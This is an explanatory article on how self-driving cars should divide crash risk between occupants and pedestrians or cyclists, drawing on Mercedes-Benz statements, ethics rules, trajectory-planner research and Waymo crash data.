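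### What Mercedes says now

In a statement on law and ethics last updated in May 2024, Mercedes-Benz says that its specialists in law, ethics, engineering and product safety work together from the start and aim to make systems that are safe for all road users. The statement doesn't say whom a car would save. The company is already building the Ethics Commission's principles into its cars. Jungo Brüngger adds that carmakers alone can't answer some of the ethical questions about fully automated driving, which is close to what Daimler said in 2016.

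In an earlier Mercedes-Benz article, *Responsibility for technological progress* (2021), Christoph Höhmann, an engineer in the legal department, describes how he and his colleagues spent months turning the German traffic rules, one by one, into software requirements. They also decided that the car should drive as well as a "model driver", which is a higher standard than the average driver. If another vehicle cuts in so closely that a collision is almost impossible to avoid, the engineers first ask how a model driver would handle it.

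The conduct of a model driver is a sensible standard for setting braking distances, but it doesn't settle a dilemma. A model driver with two seconds to choose between hitting a wall and hitting a pedestrian might do either, and a court might excuse him for a choice that Joerden would not let anyone program. The company would still have to decide what a model driver would do, so the standard doesn't spare it the choice.

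### People who bring the danger

The last sentence of Rule 9 supports the other objection, that people who help to create the risks of traffic "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". Similarly, a man whose tiger gets loose may not save himself by pushing his neighbour in front of it. A person in a car at 50 km/h gets the benefit of the trip while exposing pedestrians to a danger that they don't pose to the car.

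Milford and colleagues found that some people who work on self-driving cars reason in this way. They interviewed 46 experts, 33 of whom had direct experience developing such cars. In one of their two hypothetical cases, a boulder falls in front of the car. The occupant dies if the car carries on, and a pedestrian on the pavement dies if it swerves. After each expert answered, the interviewer changed details, such as adding people to the car or altering their ages, to see whether the answer would change.

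Eight experts kept to the same reasoning whatever the interviewer changed. The occupant, as one of them put it, "has decided to take the risk of traveling", and the pedestrian hasn't. Three others insisted just as firmly on saving the occupant. One of them said he had heard from different companies that the people in the vehicle must survive, but this is hearsay from an anonymous interviewee who named no company.

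Milford and colleagues' study is good evidence that the risk-bringer argument persuades some people who build these cars, though it is a poor guide to how many. The count of eight against three doesn't mean that experts prefer the pedestrian by almost three to one. The interviewers adapted their questions to each person's answers, so the experts didn't all face the same test, and Milford and colleagues say they can't rank the principles by importance. They found many participants through personal recommendations, nearly all the participants worked in Western countries, and six gave evasive answers. Seventeen experts appealed to the number of lives at stake, though some had doubts about how far to take that principle.

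The argument is also weaker for passengers who didn't choose the risk. When the interviewer asked about children in the car, one of the eight replied that their parents had accepted the danger for them. It is hard to believe that this counts as consent, since a five-year-old being driven to nursery hasn't agreed to the risks of the road any more than one on the pavement has. A blind man with no bus service may have agreed only because he had no other way to reach a hospital, and the Ethics Commission hoped that self-driving cars would help people like him in particular.

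In a robotaxi, it seems right to say that the maker or the operator brought the danger, not the passenger, but neither of them is in the car. The law can make an operator pay after a crash, and Schuster thought it fair that a car's keeper should pay even when he isn't at fault, because he benefits from the car and can insure it. But the law can't transfer a death to him in the same way. A defender of the pedestrian then needs a reason that doesn't depend on the passenger's choice. Joerden's reason is that nobody should escape an emergency by moving it onto someone who was safe.

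Sometimes the pedestrian caused the danger. Schuster imagined a group of drunks running into the road for fun, and thought it unjust for an innocent person to suffer for their recklessness. Several of Milford's experts agreed that people who break traffic rules bear more responsibility, though one called the idea of jaywalking unethical because it takes public space away from people. If responsibility for the danger matters, it should count against pedestrians too, although in the boulder case nobody is at fault. The software would then have to judge fault in a fraction of a second, and a child chasing a ball would look much like an adult ignoring a red light.

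### Where the objections disagree

The table below shows who dies under each rule if the car can't brake in time and every collision is fatal. "Stay on course" is the no-weighing rule applied under Joerden's premises. "Risk-bringer pays" is the strict view that the occupants must bear the harm whenever someone has to.

| Situation | Stay on course | Risk-bringer pays | Equal-weight rule | Occupant-first rule |
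|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulder ahead, 1 occupant, 1 pedestrian on the pavement | occupant | occupant | either | pedestrian |
| Boulder ahead, 4 occupants, 1 pedestrian on the pavement | occupants | occupants | pedestrian | pedestrian |
| 1 pedestrian ahead, wall at the side, 1 occupant | pedestrian | occupant | either | pedestrian |
| 3 pedestrians ahead, wall at the side, 1 occupant | pedestrians | occupant | occupant | pedestrians |

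The two objections lead to the same answer when a boulder is in the road, but not when a pedestrian is ahead and a wall is at the side. There, staying on course has the same result as the occupant-first rule that Daimler disowned. A company could sincerely refuse to weigh lives and still sell a car that runs over three people and spares one passenger. That would be unlikely to reassure the objectors who were angry about rich people in Mercedes cars.

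The Ethics Commission would not require car users to sacrifice their own lives, even to save others, so its ban on sacrificing uninvolved people is most naturally read as a ban on swerving into them. Some of Milford's experts went further and wanted the vehicle to do everything it can to avoid harming others.

The equal-weight rule conflicts with both objections in the second row, where the car kills a bystander to save four occupants. Anyone who thinks one death is better than four will count this in the rule's favour. The commission's vaccination argument partly supports the rule, but only if the rule lowers everyone's risk equally, and it doesn't obviously do so. A woman who walks everywhere is safe from boulders on the road unless cars swerve to avoid them. The equal-weight rule puts her in danger in the second row and protects her in the fourth, so whether she gains overall depends on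 how often each kind of crash happens.

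## How often the choice arises and how driving software divides risk

Von Hugo and Daimler agreed that a carmaker's main job is to keep its cars out of dilemma situations. Taylor quoted him as saying that "99 per cent of our engineering work" went into preventing them. He expected the ethical question to matter less than people believed, because an automated car would be far better than the average driver and would "drive away from" trouble early. The 99 per cent was surely a figure of speech, but it is plausible that if dilemma situations almost never happen, it hardly matters whom the car would save in one.

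### Why a car might never face the choice

Some philosophers agree with the engineers. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car going too fast to avoid a crash is also going too fast for any meaningful choice between victims. Rebecca Davnall argues that if the brakes work and somebody is inside the stopping distance, braking hard is always safer than swerving. Nyholm (2023) sets out both arguments and the replies to them in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*.

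Some arithmetic supports Davnall. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second and, braking at 8 m/s², needs about 12 metres to stop, assuming that the brakes act at once. If a pedestrian steps out one second ahead of the car, it stops in time. If he steps out half a second ahead, the car hits him at about 33 km/h. Tyres have limited grip, so a car that also steers hard can't brake as hard. Swerving therefore gives up some of the speed reduction that braking would provide, and the car may still hit him.

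The benchmark *ReactBench-AD* (2026), which tests AI driving models by inserting a hazard into the car's path, produced similar results. Braking alone could prevent every collision except some of those with a hazard half a second ahead, where 22 per cent of the samples in one data set and 28 per cent in the other were unavoidable. The hazards are artificial, so these percentages don't show how often unavoidable collisions happen on real roads. An unavoidable collision is a dilemma only if the car can also reach a second path in time, that path would seriously harm somebody else, and the car's sensors recognise both paths.

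Von Hugo's answer was much like one that Nyholm also recounts, from the novelist Dorothy Allison. Given a puzzle about whether to send the only lifeboat to five people or to one, she thought the only proper question was why nobody had provided more lifeboats.

Geoff Keeling, another philosopher, replies that the imagined crashes don't have to be likely. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes no actual gas exactly but is still useful in theory. Thinking about a forced choice can show people what their priorities are. This is a fair defence of the thought experiments, but in making it Keeling concedes that the choice may hardly ever arise.

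A better reply comes from a criticism of the trolley comparison. In 2016, Nyholm and Jilles Smids, and separately Noah Goodall, pointed out that in the trolley problem it is certain who will die, whereas a programmer has to work with probabilities. If the ethical question is about probabilities, it comes up all the time, because a car that moves away from one danger usually moves slightly closer to another, and its software determines how much closer it may go.

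Overtaking a cyclist is a good example. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, showed 18 experts a video of an automated car stuck behind a cyclist going at half its speed. The passenger has an important meeting, the opposite lane is empty, and a double yellow line forbids crossing into it. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the traffic rules. The car has to weigh the passenger's time against the cyclist's safety even though nobody is about to die, and a carmaker has to make that choice for thousands of cars at once.

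### Risk distribution, step by step

Risk distribution is the way a car's ordinary driving choices divide small chances of harm among the people nearby. Software that calculates it explicitly first generates many possible paths for the next few seconds. It predicts where everyone else is likely to go and estimates, for each path, each person's chance of being in a collision. It multiplies that chance by a score for how bad the injury would be and by the weight the programmers have given that person. It adds up the results for each path, picks the path with the lowest total, and repeats the process a fraction of a second later.

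The injury score depends heavily on mass. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, calculate how much each party's speed changes in the crash by multiplying the closing speed by the other party's share of the combined mass. If a 1,900 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by 95 per cent of the closing speed and the car's by 5 per cent. A curve fitted to American crash data then converts the change in speed into a score between 0 and 1.

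In this example with invented numbers, a car is passing between a cyclist and a truck. If it stays in the middle of its lane, the chance of a collision is 4 in a million for the cyclist and 1 in a million for the occupant. If it moves towards the truck, both chances become 2 in a million. A collision has a harm score of 0.5 for the cyclist and 0.1 for the occupant. The total risk is 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 = 2.1 per million if the car stays put and 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2 per million if it moves over. Under an equal-weight rule, the car moves over. It stays put only if the software weights the occupant's harm more than ten times as heavily as the cyclist's.

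Few people would defend a factor of ten, but smaller weights can also matter because a real planner has many paths to choose from. Suppose the car could move even closer to the truck, so that the cyclist's chance falls to 1.6 and the occupant's rises to 3.5.

| Path | Cyclist's risk | Occupant's risk | Total, equal weights | Total, occupant × 2 | Total, occupant × 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the middle | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | **3.1** |
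| Move over | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | **1.4** | 3.2 |
| Move over further | 0.8 | 0.35 | **1.15** | 1.5 | 4.65 |

Doubling the occupant's weight is now enough to change the path. The choice also depends on the harm scores. A score of 0.1 suits a glancing contact with a truck going the same way. If the truck is oncoming and the score is 0.8, the car in the original two-path example stays on its current path once the occupant's weight exceeds 1.25.

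Occupants wouldn't notice any of this, but it adds up over a fleet. If the cars pass 100 million cyclists a year, staying in the middle leads to 400 collisions with cyclists and 100 with trucks, while moving over leads to 200 of each. Under an occupant-first rule strong enough to keep the cars in the middle, many more cyclists would be injured, even though no car ever faced a dilemma.

### The Munich planner and its successors

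Geisslinger and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, built a complete planner along these lines, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023. It combines five principles:

- **Total risk:** prefer the path with the lowest average risk across all road users.
- **Equality:** penalise large differences between one road user's risk and another's.
- **Worst case:** keep the worst possible injury as small as possible, however unlikely it is.
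- **Responsibility:** give less weight to the risk of whoever created the danger.
- **Maximum acceptable risk:** rule out any path above a fixed limit unless nothing better is available.

These principles can conflict. In the cyclist example, a path that put both people at 0.7 would divide the risk equally but raise the total from 1.15 to 1.4. Kirchmair and Paulo replied to the Munich group in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). According to a later paper by Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo objected that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles may directly oppose each other.

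The responsibility principle turns the argument about people who create the danger into a numerical discount on the risk they face. The risk to every motor vehicle counts for slightly less because of its mass, however well it is driven. The risk to a pedestrian who breaks the rules also counts for less, partly to discourage people from jumping in front of cars that they know will brake. Geisslinger and colleagues never let this discount reach 100 per cent, because the car would then ignore that person's safety entirely.

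They compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which considers only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignores risk. They ran each planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. Both planners that considered risk were safer for everyone than the standard one. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the ethical planner kept the car about as safe as the selfish planner did and made vulnerable road users much safer. These road users still faced more risk than the car, since the same collision hurts them more.

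The results for simulated crashes were less clear. Total harm to other road users was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners, though there were few crashes to count. The simulated traffic also didn't react to the car, so Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility principle out of the test. They weighted the other principles equally as an example and thought society should decide the actual weights. A university press release on Presseportal announced plans to test the software on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR.

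Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used a similar measure of risk but trained their software by trial and error on 1,300 traffic scenarios recorded by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, and tested it on 75 new ones. Under the strictest safety limit, the average risk to others was 0.398 for a baseline trained without any risk term, 0.099 for the selfish version and 0.071 for the ethical one. Most of the benefit to others therefore came from training the car to avoid collisions at all, even selfishly, which somewhat supports von Hugo. The ethical version also had the lower risk to the car itself, at 0.029 against 0.041, although the selfish version did better under the loosest limit.

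In one test scenario, which resembles the cyclist example, the car is behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with heavy oncoming traffic. The baseline tried to overtake and left an uncomfortably small gap, while the ethical version stayed back.

Li and Okhrin also published the scores they used in training. The software loses 10 points for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 15 for leaving the road, and it gains 25 for arriving. On those scores alone, leaving the road is as bad as hitting a pedestrian. They probably didn't intend this as a moral judgement, but it shows how a weight can enter driving software as a setting chosen to make training work.

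The planner in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for how predictable the car is to others. Cutting in from another driver's blind spot may be safe by the car's own calculation, but the other driver doesn't know the car is there. Tolksdorf and colleagues ran 683 simulated scenarios with an egoistic planner, an altruistic planner that counted only other people's risk, and a collective planner that gave the car's risk and other people's equal weight. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic planner had the highest total risk, because it put the car in much more danger for little extra benefit to anyone else.

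The simulated traffic didn't react to the car here either, and Tolksdorf and colleagues set by hand how uncertain the other drivers were. The exact percentages would probably differ on a real street. But all three projects found that a car can make other people considerably safer with little or no added risk to its occupants, so a strong occupant-first rule would give occupants very little extra protection in everyday driving.

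### What crash records show

Waymo has the largest published record for Level 4 cars. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around five American cities. The company compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes involving pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 93% |
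| Injury crashes involving cyclists | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Injury crashes involving motorcyclists | 8 | 43 | 82% |
| Airbag deployments in the Waymo car, per million miles | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

The last row is the closest to a figure for occupants, but it is only a rough guide. Airbags may not go off when another car hits from behind, and injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another fell by only 48 per cent. Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, partly to avoid focusing too much on its own passengers. The federal crash reports don't give the number of people hurt at each level of severity either, so nobody can use them to calculate separate injury rates for people inside and outside the cars.

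The record puts a rough limit on how often a choice between the occupant and a vulnerable road user arises. The table includes 24 injury crashes with vulnerable road users, or one every 11 million miles. Even if every one had involved such a choice, someone driving 10,000 miles a year would face it less than once every thousand years on average. A car that crashed into a wall to spare a pedestrian would normally count as a single-vehicle crash, and Waymo had no single-vehicle crashes in which an airbag deployed, against 54 expected from human drivers. These figures cover city streets and not motorways, where swerving is more likely to kill the occupant.

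No well-documented crash of an automated car appears to show its software choosing between an occupant and someone outside, but crash reports rarely describe the paths that the software rejected, so a choice could go unrecorded. The best-known crashes had other causes. In 2016, one of Google's test cars hit a bus, and the company promised to make its software better at predicting what buses do. That year, a Tesla driver died when the car's sensors failed to distinguish a white truck from the bright sky. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that an attentive safety driver could have avoided that crash. American investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture.

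Crash totals also can't show what weights the software uses. In the invented example, human drivers passing the cyclist might have 20 collisions with cyclists and 10 with trucks per million passes. A fleet that stays in the middle of the lane might cut cyclist collisions by 80 per cent and truck collisions by 90 per cent, while a fleet that moves over might cut them by 90 and 80 per cent. Both would look excellent in a safety report, although in the three-path table the first fleet weights occupants 11 times as heavily as cyclists and the second only twice as heavily. A car that weights everyone equally but is bad at spotting cyclists could also produce the first pattern. So the slightly larger reduction in the airbag row of Waymo's table is not evidence of an occupant-first rule.

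### Mercedes in 2026

Baldwin rode through San Francisco with von Hugo in a 2027 electric CLA running MB.Drive Assist Pro, a Level 2 system for city streets that Mercedes describes as a co-driver. When a pedestrian looked about to step into the road in the middle of a block, the car immediately moved over. Baldwin called the movement subtle.

This is the same manoeuvre as in the cyclist example. It adds almost no risk for the occupants when the lane alongside is empty, but if a truck is there, the software needs a way to determine how far to move.

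The Level 4 cars von Hugo was talking about in 2016 are still in development. Mercedes-Benz's *S-Class robotaxi offering* (2025) announced a project with the Chinese software company Momenta and the operator Lumo, starting with test cars in Abu Dhabi. Mercedes also has permission to run Level 4 tests on certain roads in Beijing. In January, Mercedes-Benz's *Future robotaxi ecosystem* (2026) added a second project, with the chipmaker Nvidia and Uber, and said the first Abu Dhabi test cars would come "later this year". On 16 October, Mercedes and Nvidia extended their partnership. Nordqvist (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving*, reports that Level 4 luxury-car services were still a development objective. Zurvas (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines*, quotes the aim as safe, highly automated driving "in the next decade".

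In its press release on the robotaxi, Mercedes-Benz describes backup systems for steering, braking, computing and power. These should prevent some emergencies, and they address von Hugo's earlier concern about faults in a car whose driver has let go of the wheel. But the company doesn't explain how the software weighs a passenger against a pedestrian, and neither Mercedes nor its partners appear to have published any such weights. The EU's ban on ranking occupants above people outside the car wouldn't cover a fleet in Abu Dhabi.

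Nvidia is supplying much of the driving software for the Uber project, including AI models called Alpamayo. If a model learns to drive from examples, how it divides risk depends on its training data and scoring. Engineers don't have to set a weight for the occupant's safety, so there may be no number to publish. Outsiders could still estimate one by staging the scene with the cyclist and the truck many times, changing the gaps and measuring where the car goes. Mercedes doesn't appear to have published a test like that for the S-Class either.
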